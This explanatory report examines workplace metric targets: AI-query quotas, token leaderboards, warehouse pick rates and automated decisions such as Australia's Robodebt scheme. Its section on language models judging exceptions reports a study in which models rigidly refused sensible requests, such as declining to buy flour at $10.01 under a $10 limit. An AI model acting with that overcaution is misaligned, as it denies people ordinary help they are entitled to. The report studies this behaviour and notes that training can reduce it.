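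## How do employees respond when firms turn digital traces into targets?

Most employers already hold records of what their staff do. Office software logs messages, searches and keystrokes, and warehouse scanners log every item a worker picks up. These digital traces cost almost nothing to collect, so managers are tempted to set targets based on them. In 2025 and 2026, several firms set targets for employees' use of AI, and some employees raised their counts by making pointless requests. Warehouse workers have fewer ways to fake their figures, and the main concern there is injury.

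### A quota for questions

The best evidence comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of a large medical-device company in China under the pseudonym MedTech Corp. In March 2025 the company gave its non-production staff an AI assistant that could search the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could use it to write a customer profile and a sales pitch in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. Even so, only 14.8% of employees tried it in the first month.

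The company then required about 5,000 employees to send the assistant at least 200 queries a month, or roughly ten a working day. It gave employees a formal warning the first time they missed the target and fined them 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they missed it repeatedly. It is easier for a company to count queries than to tell whether the answers helped employees do their jobs.

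The quota probably did get people to try the tool. By the end of April, 46% of employees had used it at least once, and 31% of all employees had first used it that month. The quota began in every branch at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and some people would have tried the assistant anyway. But so many first uses in one month make the quota the most likely cause. By the end of June, 59.1% had used it, so about two in five employees had still never sent a query after three months.

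Many who did use it stopped at or soon after 200 queries. In any given month, 12% of users sent exactly 200, and 95% sent no more than 220 (including those who fell short). They also put off many queries until the end of the month. Each working day in the first half accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, and each of the last few days for 7% to 8%.

The researchers had the text of every query. They counted a query as repeated if it exactly matched one the same employee had sent earlier that month, and used a language model to judge whether each query was related to work. The model's labels agreed closely with three human annotators' labels on a sample of 1,000. While the quota was 200, 31% of queries were repeated or off-task. Some of the repeats may have been honest attempts to get a better answer. But a new question about work was not counted as padding even if the employee never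 read the reply, so the real amount of padding could be higher.

### Halving the quota

Branches reported that their staff found 200 queries time-consuming and difficult, and in July 2025 headquarters lowered the quota to 100 without first looking at the queries. Headquarters announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and branches disagreed about what it meant. Nineteen switched at once and eight more switched by December, while 15 kept enforcing the old quota for the rest of the year. The assistant showed employees how many queries they had sent but not how many they needed, so they relied on their branch for the quota.

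This muddle allowed Gong and colleagues to estimate the effect of the lower quota. They compared changes in behaviour in branches that had switched with changes over the same months in branches that had not, much as Propper and her co-authors had compared England with Scotland. The method assumes that behaviour in the two groups would have changed in the same way without the switch. Before the switch, the groups had similar staff and AI use, and the researchers found no sign that their trends differed. Many employees in the branches that had not switched kept sending about 200 queries, so news of the lower quota had apparently not changed their habits.

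The lower quota reduced the average by 29 queries per employee a month, or 30%. Repeated and off-task queries accounted for 26 of those 29. The average fell by much less than 100 because it includes people who had never come near the old quota. This simple comparison of the two quotas shows that other behaviour changed too.

| Among employees who used the assistant | Quota of 200 | Quota of 100 |
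|---|---|---|
| Sent exactly the required number | 12% | 11% |
| Went more than 10% over it | 5% | 25% |
| Share of queries repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

Useful queries fell by only 2.7 a month on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the margin of error allows for a drop of about 12. When the researchers let each branch have its own trend over time, the estimated drop was larger and marginally significant, so the company may have lost some useful queries along with the padding. But employees also sent 11.5 more queries a month that got the top score for relevance to their work.

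Monthly sales also rose by 7% after the switch among the more than 500 salespeople for whom Gong and colleagues had individual figures. The margin of error runs from roughly 1% to 14%, and they all worked in just eight branches, although leaving out any one branch made little difference. Saved time alone is unlikely to explain the gain. In a 160-hour month, 7% is about 11 hours, so each of the 29 missing queries would have had to take more than 20 minutes. The last-minute rush may have also hurt sales by pulling salespeople away from customers at the end of the month, or salespeople may have used the assistant better once they could stop padding. The data cannot separate these explanations.

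The quota probably got thousands of people past their first reluctance, and the company then did better by asking for less. This fits the multitask pay model, in which a weaker incentive can be the better one. The study does not show that the company should have had no quota, or that 100 was the best number. The researchers used AI to read every query, which the company could also have done at little cost. But if the company had fined people for sending too few *relevant* queries, employees would have had a reason to make pointless ones sound relevant, much as some of the caption writers changed their work for an AI judge.

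### Token leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

Something similar happened at American technology companies in 2026, with tokens instead of queries. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies usually charge by the number of tokens their models read and write. In *A 50-year-old economics law*, Lopopolo (2026) explains that token counts are attractive because they offer about as concrete a metric as possible for an "AI transformation", which is about as abstract as a company's goals get. Running up the count for its own sake became known as "tokenmaxxing".

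At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, named after Anthropic's Claude models. It covered more than 85,000 staff, listed the 250 heaviest users of AI tokens and gave the leaders titles such as "Token Legend". Neither Mark Zuckerberg nor Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, made the list. Huxiu's *当 Token 成为绩效，员工被赶进了新赛马场* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, repeats figures that *Fortune* took from the news outlet The Information. The leaderboard recorded over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, of which the top user consumed about 281 billion. At $5 per million, that user's tokens would cost $1.4 million, though nobody outside Meta knows what it paid. Bosworth had praised an engineer who spent as much on tokens as he earned and produced five to ten times as much work. The leaderboard closed two days after it became public.

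Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. Its leaderboard, Kirorank, scored staff on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. To climb the ranking, some employees had AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, do unnecessary work at Amazon's expense. Amazon closed Kirorank in May, and senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). The company said that the dashboard had been a test version and never a formal or approved tool. If so, the ranking is unlikely to have decided pay, and status and worry about their jobs may have been enough to make employees game it.

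Wasted tokens are expensive for the firm, and spending can rise quickly even without a leaderboard. Osmonbekov cites an Axios report that one unnamed company accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in a month because it had set no limits on use. Colleagues also end up with extra work. Shopify's chief executive, Toby Lütke, who had told staff that using AI was a baseline expectation, complained in September about "slop grenades", AI-written emails and code that other people have to check.

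In guidance for its software engineers published on 27 October, Amazon called token counts and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures and warned that targets for them would add cost and complexity. It said engineers who find that AI does not help with their work should explain why to their manager, and described this as "a finding, not a failing". But Amazon kept the metrics. Human Resources Director's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026) quotes the company's view that they have correlated well with the results that matter and remain appropriate for judging teams and careers if used with care. Amazon said managers should look at the lowest 10% of users to learn why they use AI so little, and at the highest 10% to see whether they are delivering more. The guidance does not state whether the figures count towards formal reviews or promotions.

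Checking what heavy users deliver is sensible, and would have exposed the agents running pointless tasks. The correlation between AI use and productivity is weaker support for pushing other teams to use more AI. Amazon's most productive teams may have adopted it sooner because they were already good, in which case more use would not make the others equally productive. The company also describes teams that are not increasing their "output metrics" as falling behind, so it is partly judging one count by another. Lopopolo cites a study of more than 100,000 developers in which AI coding agents increased lines of code by 741% but software releases by only 20%, which is about seven times as much code per release. A manager who counted lines would greatly overestimate the progress, even if nobody was gaming the metric.

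Amazon now also tracks "normalised deployments", which measure whether engineers regularly use AI to write useful code. This measure is closer to what the company wants than a token count, though it depends on who decides which code counts as useful.

### Usage scores and the Meta layoffs

Employees have much more reason to worry about usage scores when their company is cutting jobs. In April 2026 Meta announced that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. In July, 26 of them sued. They claim that Meta used keystroke records, token dashboards and AI-assisted performance rankings to help choose whom to lay off, instead of relying on "the considered judgment of managers who knew the work" (complaint quoted in Ars Technica, *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans*, 2026). All 26 had taken protected leave, such as medical or parental leave. Someone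 on leave sends no queries and types nothing, and the employees allege that Meta made no allowance for this (Ortutay and Olson, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*, 2026).

Meta denies the allegation. In a sworn declaration, a human-resources director said that business leaders had made every layoff decision, using criteria such as job level, skills, location and past performance ratings, and that AI had made none (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*). Neither side has proved what happened, and their accounts may conflict less than they appear to. If usage scores influenced the performance ratings, managers could have made every decision themselves and an employee's leave could still have affected the outcome.

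Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs on 17 July. He found that the case raised "serious questions" but that the employees had not shown they were likely to win. He also thought money could later make up for most of the harm, such as lost pay. The main claims will go to private arbitration. Wiessner, in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*, notes that workers often know little about how their employer uses AI, and that arbitration can keep such claims from being tested in public. This case may therefore never reveal how much the scores mattered.

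### Pick rates in warehouses

Warehouse pickers scan each item they take from the shelves, and software turns the scans into an hourly rate. This rate is much closer to output than a token count is, because nearly every scan is an item a customer has ordered, and a picker cannot raise it by leaving an agent running overnight. The scanner also shows gaps between scans, which Amazon has called "time off task". A gap might mean that the worker was idle, but it might also mean that a machine had jammed or the toilet was a long walk away.

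Because workers have little room to game the rate, they mostly have to move faster to raise it, and may skip the slower, safer way to lift a box. This can hurt their backs without making the rate any less accurate. In December 2024, the staff of a US Senate committee chaired by Bernie Sanders published a report on Amazon, *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*. They calculated that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. They also described two internal Amazon studies. Project Soteria linked speed to injuries and recommended easing the pressure. Project Elderwand estimated how many repetitive movements a picker could make in a shift before the risk to the back became too great. According to the committee's staff, Amazon did not adopt the main recommendations.

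Amazon said the report was factually wrong. It said that a second internal team had reviewed Soteria and found its conclusions invalid, that the company does not set fixed quotas, and that its US recordable injury rate had fallen by 28% since 2019. Both sides' injury figures can be right, because a rate can fall and still be above average. The figures cannot show how much of the difference between Amazon's injury rate and that of other warehouses comes from pick rates, because Amazon's warehouses also differ in their layout, their robots and the goods they handle.

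Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran separated some of these factors in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, a study of robots in Amazon's warehouses. Severe injuries were about 40% lower in the warehouses with robots, but less severe ones were about 77% higher. Robots spare people long walks and some heavy lifting, but they also bring shelves to pickers faster, so managers can expect more picks an hour. This supports the link between pace and injury, although the researchers compared warehouses with and without robots, not warehouses with different quotas.

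Lorry drivers provide clearer evidence that an accurate record can divert effort. Since late 2017 most American lorries have had to carry a device that automatically logs driving hours, which drivers used to write down and often falsified. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (2021) that drivers then broke the limits on hours less often, but accidents did not fall. Drivers at small firms were caught speeding and driving unsafely more often, apparently because they were trying to cover the same distance in the time allowed.

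### When monitoring helped

Other firms have gained from monitoring with no sign of such harm. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to flag likely theft by waiters, such as cancelling a bill after the customer has paid cash. In *Cleaning House* (2015), they found that theft fell and revenue rose by about 7%, far more than the stolen money could explain. Waiters who could no longer steal seem to have put more effort into selling. The revenue gain is persuasive evidence because the software monitored theft, so it gave waiters no reason to inflate sales. However, the study did not measure stress.

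In *The Impact of Management Practices on Employee Productivity* (2020), Greer Gosnell, John List and Robert Metcalfe describe an eight-month experiment with 335 Virgin Atlantic captains, whose fuel efficiency the airline measured using flight data. All the captains knew that the airline was monitoring their fuel use. Some also got monthly feedback, and some got personal targets, with no pay or penalty attached. Captains became more efficient, especially those with targets, and the researchers also found gains in job satisfaction. The targets covered things that save fuel directly, such as taxiing with one engine off, and captains could ignore them when safety required it.

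In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2023), Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples, with more than 23,000 people in all. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance on average, and a small increase in stress. An average near zero can hide large effects in both directions, and many of the samples came from surveys or laboratories. Still, the finding on performance is a reason to doubt a vendor who promises that monitoring alone will make staff more productive.

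### Why some metrics last

Token leaderboards disappeared within weeks largely because the companies paid for the gaming. The cost appeared on a bill, and nobody could claim that a pointless task had helped a customer. In the Chinese company, the gaming mostly took up staff time, which appeared on no bill, and headquarters learned of it only because employees complained. If they had been more afraid to speak up, the quota of 200 might have lasted much longer.

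Firms have kept pick rates despite years of criticism because they are useful to the firm. A faster picker sends out more parcels, but the worker bears much of the harm and may develop a back injury years later whose cause the two sides can dispute. Amazon has adjusted the system without abandoning it. In 2021 it began to average time off task over a longer period, which makes the record less sensitive to one bad afternoon but does not reduce the pace. American states including California have since passed laws on warehouse quotas. Because an accurate measure of output can harm employees for years without costing the firm much, they can be safer under a poor proxy that soon embarrasses the managers who chose it.

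Formal rules also outlast informal ones. Amazon could switch off a dashboard it had never approved, but its target for weekly AI use remained. At the medical-device company, managers in 15 of the 42 branches studied were still enforcing the 200-query quota in December, months after headquarters decided it was too high.

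## What is lost when a score triggers the decision without a person?

A branch manager at the medical-device company could decide not to fine someone who had missed the quota because of a week in hospital. Some institutions have removed this step and let a score trigger the decision without a person judging the case first. This arrangement, called an automated trigger, is cheap and applies the same rule to everyone. But it removes discretion, which is an official's or employee's freedom to interpret a rule or score in light of the case. Staff use discretion to catch cases where the score is misleading, though some also use it to favour people they like. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm can follow when nobody can correct a mistake, while research on bail shows that people who overrule a score are often wrong.

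### The work that discretion does

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that teachers, police officers and welfare workers in effect make public policy when they decide individual cases. Legislators cannot foresee every case, and staff rarely have time to apply every rule in full. Suppose a benefits office has to stop paying anyone who misses an appointment. When a claimant misses one on the morning of a bus strike, a clerk who knows about the strike books another appointment instead. This bends the rule, but probably in a way the people who wrote it would have wanted. But Lipsky also described how overworked staff ration their attention and favour the clients most likely to succeed, like the "creaming" in Campbell's employment office.

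The work-to-rule strikes that Scott described, in which employees follow every rule exactly, show how much an organisation depends on this flexibility. In the summer of 1968, American air traffic controllers kept strictly to the official distances between aircraft, which they had often shortened to keep traffic moving, and busy airports had long delays. The usual shortcuts may have carried some risk, so a smoothly running workplace doesn't prove that its staff are bending the right rules. But software that applies a rule automatically always follows it exactly, as the controllers did that summer.

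Automation also moves discretion to other people. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by the Dutch researchers Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, describes how this happened at agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Officials first dealt with people directly, then worked through screens that listed the questions to ask, and eventually the computer decided most cases. The remaining choices belonged to the people who designed the system and turned the law into code. A programmer who defines "income" or "household" affects every later case, usually without meeting the people concerned.

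Automation can keep officials from using their judgement even when the legislature wants them to. In 2022 Australia changed its law to give officials more discretion over whether to stop payments to job seekers who had not completed required activities. Nobody updated the largely automated system to include the new step, and it went on stopping payments incorrectly for more than two years, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*.

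### How Robodebt turned a correct figure into a false debt

Australians on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office's figure was what each employer had paid them over a longer period, often a whole financial year. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services compared the two to find people who seemed to have earned more than they had reported. Unless they could explain the difference, it divided the tax figure evenly among the fortnights. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, used this simple arithmetic and not AI. Even when the tax figure was correct, the average was a valid proxy for fortnightly income only for people with steady pay.

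Take someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the financial year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. The real income was A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and nothing for the next 13. If the employer had given the whole year as the period of work, the system assumed A$1,000 in every fortnight. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The calculation then runs as follows:

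- Benefit received: 13 × 500 = A$6,500, all of it correctly paid.
- Supposed overpayment per fortnight: 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450.
- Supposed debt: 13 × 450 = A$5,850.
- With the 10% penalty that the department could add: A$6,435.

The person owes nothing, yet gets a demand to repay almost all the benefit they received. Many claimants had irregular incomes like this. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission into the scheme, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that averaging worked particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

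The Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains how the demand came about. The department wrote to people about differences up to five years old, although its website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. It left its compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would reply online. If they did not reply, perhaps because they had moved house, the system averaged their income. It did the same if they confirmed the annual total, and nobody warned them that this could create a debt. The department then deducted money from their benefits, sent in debt collectors or took their tax refunds.

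Before Robodebt, a mismatch was only a reason to look at the file. Compliance officers examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact dates. In the example above, a single phone call could have established that the job had ended halfway through the year. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017, it had averaged the earnings of 99,404 people, or 76% of those with debts under the online system.

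### Who could have stopped it

Many people noticed what was wrong. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, and the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, both received warnings. The table combines the Royal Commission's overview with the internal correspondence that Macdonald (2023) collected in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

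| When | Who objected or investigated | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers and policy staff at Social Services warned that averaging did not fit the law | The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change |
| Early 2016 | Compliance officer Colleen Taylor told a supervisor that staff had to "ignore evidence that no debt exists" | Averaging continued |
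| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme | Officials misled the Ombudsman, whose favourable report ministers then cited as proof that the scheme was lawful |
| Up to 2018 | Tribunal members cancelled individual debts because averaging could not prove them | The department corrected those cases and ignored the reasoning, which was easier because the decisions were unpublished |
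| August 2018 | Outside solicitors advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible | Nobody asked for a final version |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,070 each on average, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It later refunded the money and cancelled the debts. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia approved up to A$475 million in further compensation, on top of a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. Part of the further compensation is for people who developed a psychiatric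 illness after someone close to them died, where a false debt had contributed to the death.

Judgments about the officials involved grew harsher as more documents came out. When the same court approved the earlier settlement, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to assume a "stuff-up". Two years later, the Royal Commission found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people.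 It referred no one for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

Automation is therefore only part of the explanation. Averaging would have been just as unlawful if clerks had done it by hand, and an early version of the scheme used staff, who had to raise debts from the tax data when nobody replied. Taylor could see that some of these debts were false but had no power to drop them. Automation added volume and rigidity. The Royal Commission criticised the rigidity, describing business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action" in a passage quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The change also moved the work of finding mistakes from trained officers with legal powers to claimants, many of whom could not find an old payslip or understand how the department had calculated the debt.

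### A person in the loop with little room to differ

Keeping a person in the process helps only if that person can disagree with the score. Whether a person could do so is the central dispute in a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients will need rehabilitation after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth Group, the parent of America's largest health insurer, bought the tool's owner, naviHealth, in 2020. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers provide under the public programme for older people. The plaintiffs allege that the companies used nH Predict to deny care that the policies covered, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's summary in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026).

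The news site STAT reported that, according to internal documents, managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool had projected (InsuranceNewsNet, *Minnesota judge*). For a patient with a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the goal applied to the average across an employee's patients, the employee would have had to send others home earlier to let one patient stay three days longer. Either way, turning the prediction into a target would have given a nurse who thought a patient was not ready to go home a reason to keep quiet, even if a person signed every decision.

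The company denies this. A spokesperson said the tool does not make coverage decisions and only helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need. The company says decisions follow the government's criteria and the terms of the plan (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). Both accounts could be partly true, since staff could make every formal decision while managers judged them by how closely their decisions matched the projection.

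No court has yet decided who is right. Former patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several of their claims but let them pursue two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over many of its internal documents, including records of whether it had designed the tool to override doctors' judgement (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether the company could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

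The complaint also alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate does not show that 90% of all denials are wrong. But if both figures are right, appeals correct very few of the mistakes, however good the people who hear them are.

In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, officials still reviewed by hand the applications that software scored as riskiest, whereas Australia's scheme removed officials who might have spotted false debts. Until 2019 the Dutch tax authority treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small error, such as a missing signature. The software counted foreign nationality against the applicant. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) found that the system did not tell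 officials why it had flagged a family. The authority also read the law as all or nothing, and the highest administrative court long agreed. Many officials applied this harsh rule to people they already suspected. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

### An assessor who cannot change the result

Australia has since introduced another system that staff have little power to override. When an older person applies for help at home, a trained assessor records their health, mobility and circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns one of eight levels of funding. The health department says the algorithm is a set of rules, not AI (HelloCare, 2025). Liao, writing on an Australian aged-care advice site, says assessors have been unable to change the level since November 2025, even when they are sure it is wrong.

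Guidance from May 2025 allowed assessors to adjust the results, but a Senate inquiry heard that officials had decided to remove this power before the 2024–25 budget, roughly a year earlier (The Medical Republic, *What are human assessors good for*). According to a department email, officials called assessment delegates formally make each decision but must follow the method that the rules prescribe (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool*, 2026). The named official therefore has no choice about the decision an older person receives.

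In October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He recommended letting officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). A Senate committee called for a similar change in November, and its interim report linked flawed scoring to severe delays in care (Yesil, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, 2026). The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027.

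The department argues that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently. This is a serious argument, because if assessors could raise the funding level of anyone they felt sorry for, people with less sympathetic assessors would wait longer. The department also drew on more than 200,000 completed assessments when it revised the algorithm. The Ombudsman found that the system has no good way to correct a mistake, but he did not test whether its results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong.

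The department now lets assessors reopen and amend a completed assessment, but not overrule the result. *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*, in The Medical Republic, reports that critics call this a workaround. Editing the answers could also make the data less accurate, because an assessor who is certain that a frail man needs more help may be tempted to record him as slightly less able to climb stairs than he is. He would get the right care, but the department's records would wrongly suggest that the algorithm had worked well, whereas an open override would have left evidence of its mistake.

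### When people overrule the score

The best evidence against human discretion comes from American bail hearings, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City cases to predict who would miss a court date. They estimated that it could have cut missed dates by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to about 42% without more missed dates. These estimates come from simulations, and nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing strict and lenient judges who received similar cases.

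Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang reported in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overruled its recommendation, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked, and to react less to dramatic recent events.

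Overrides can also be prejudiced or mistaken. Kentucky began to recommend release without cash bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), by Alex Albright, found that judges then overruled the recommendation more often for black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores. *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The more often managers overruled the test, the sooner their hires left.

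Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. Software gives them a risk score, and for a time a technical fault made it show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). Staff could see other information about the family, so a wrong score could look odd.

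The case for letting staff overrule a score is strongest where they have relevant information that the score leaves out and someone can later check whether they were right. A judge who overrules a bail algorithm is often weighing much the same facts less consistently, and the mistake shows up only as a slightly higher rate of missed court dates. A compliance officer with a claimant's payslips has information that the Robodebt calculation left out, and can prove it. A nurse treating a rehabilitation patient, or an assessor who has visited an applicant's home, probably has such information too. But nobody has measured their overrides as carefully as the judges', and the bail studies are a reason not to assume that they would all be good.

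The bail studies also evaluate decisions by outcomes that courts record. If a judge releases a mother to keep her children out of care, the data may not show that benefit. The studies can therefore miss some of the good that discretion does, though this does not account for overrides that are no better than random.

### Could a language model judge the exceptions?

Older automated systems could use only the facts their designers had created fields for. A language model can read a claimant's letter explaining that the job ended in December and compare it with the dates in the file. It can do this for every case at little cost, so a department would no longer have to choose between carefully reviewing 20,000 cases a year and sending 20,000 unchecked letters a week.

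Models were too strict in early tests. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025), Matthew DosSantos DiSorbo, Harang Ju and Sinan Aral gave people and models decisions in which following a policy to the letter made little sense. One was whether to buy flour for a cake when it cost $10.01 and the limit was $10. Most people bought it, while the models tended to refuse. Telling the models to reason within an ethical framework did not help, and asking them to reason step by step helped only a little. Training them on people's decisions and explanations worked much better, and the improvement carried over to new situations. Developers therefore seem able to reduce excessive strictness.

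Whether they should change it depends on the task. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, an appeal in a war-crimes case that other researchers had given to American federal judges. In *Judge AI* (2025), they report that precedent influenced the model but sympathy for the defendant did not, while the judges had shown the opposite pattern. Their 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, found that the newer GPT-5 applied the law correctly more often than human judges in another experiment. A benefits claimant might welcome a decision-maker that ignores sympathy if the alternative is a suspicious official like those in the Dutch scandal, but regret it after missing an appointment to sit with a dying parent.

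A model that follows the law closely might have rejected Robodebt's unlawful averaging. But the department would have chosen the model's instructions, and it had already ignored its own staff, the tribunal and a draft legal opinion. Colleen Taylor noticed the problem without any software, and a model that detected it just as quickly would have had no more power than she did to stop the debts unless somebody had given it that power.

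People also game exceptions. If a model grants relief to people who describe hardship well, advisers will learn which descriptions work, and people who can't write one or pay for help will be less likely to get relief. Human officials can be fooled too, but a trick that works on one may fail on the next, whereas a trick that works on a model may work in every office that uses it. Errors that no one induced would spread in the same way.

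A safer first step would be to use models to find doubtful cases for people to decide. A model could read every file before a demand goes out, hold back those where a letter or payslip contradicts the score, and pass them to an officer who can cancel the debt. Australia could test this on old Robodebt files, since it now knows that many of the debts were false. The test would count how many false debts the model caught and how many genuine overpayments it wrongly held back. It would need to include people who never replied, because their files may contain nothing that contradicts the averaged figure, and a model can do little for them unless someone phones them first.

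## Do competition and public accountability correct the drift, or could it become permanent?

When an institution harms people by following a score, customers can leave, staff can object, journalists can investigate, and courts and voters can punish those responsible. These pressures work best when outsiders can see the harm and the institution loses something by continuing. They have ended some bad uses of metrics within weeks, but others have lasted for years. Some AI researchers fear that software will eventually weaken all these pressures together, so that nobody can bring institutions back to their purpose. There is good evidence that drift can last for years, but the idea that it could become permanent is still conjecture.

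### When customers leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Exit works even if nobody explains what went wrong, as long as enough people leave. Suppose the energy company earns £60 a year from each customer and saves £3 of that customer's costs by neglecting return calls. The neglect is profitable unless about 5% of customers leave because of it.

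Many customers cannot tell that they have a reason to leave. Economists use the term credence goods for things whose quality buyers cannot judge even after the purchase, such as a car repair that may not have been necessary. For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Zurich. More than a quarter of the dentists recommended treatment anyway, and the number of dentists nearby made no significant difference to how often this happened.

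Customers may also leave because a business is honest. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests for *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Garages with more local competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Drivers wanted a certificate, and the people who breathed the exhaust were not the garages' customers.

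English hospitals have competed under two sets of rules. In the 1990s, health authorities and some family doctors bought care from them and bargained over the price. These buyers could see waiting times, but hospitals' death rates were not public. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found in *Competition and Quality* (2008) that hospitals facing more competition had shorter waits but more deaths after heart attacks. From 2006, patients could choose their hospital, and the government fixed the price of each treatment. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper found in *Death by Market Power* (2013) that this competition saved lives without raising costs. Competition therefore seems to help when hospitals can win patients only through quality, and to do harm when they can save money on things the buyer does not see.

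Losing customers does little to improve an institution if its funding continues anyway. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries had taken much of their business. The government covered the losses, and the customers who would have complained loudest had already switched. A care home could lose its most demanding families in the same way and be left with residents who have nobody to speak for them.

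### When people complain, object or vote

Complaints are a poor check when an institution is judged by how few it receives. In the 1990s the New York police began using a system called CompStat to hold commanders responsible for crime figures. Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in Brooklyn, secretly recorded supervisors pressing officers to downgrade crimes or not to take reports. In 2009 fellow officers took him from his home to a hospital, which held him in a psychiatric ward for six days. The *Village Voice* published his recordings in 2010, and an internal police investigation confirmed much of what he had said. Victims' complaints had little effect on the figures because the people who recorded them had a reason to discard them.

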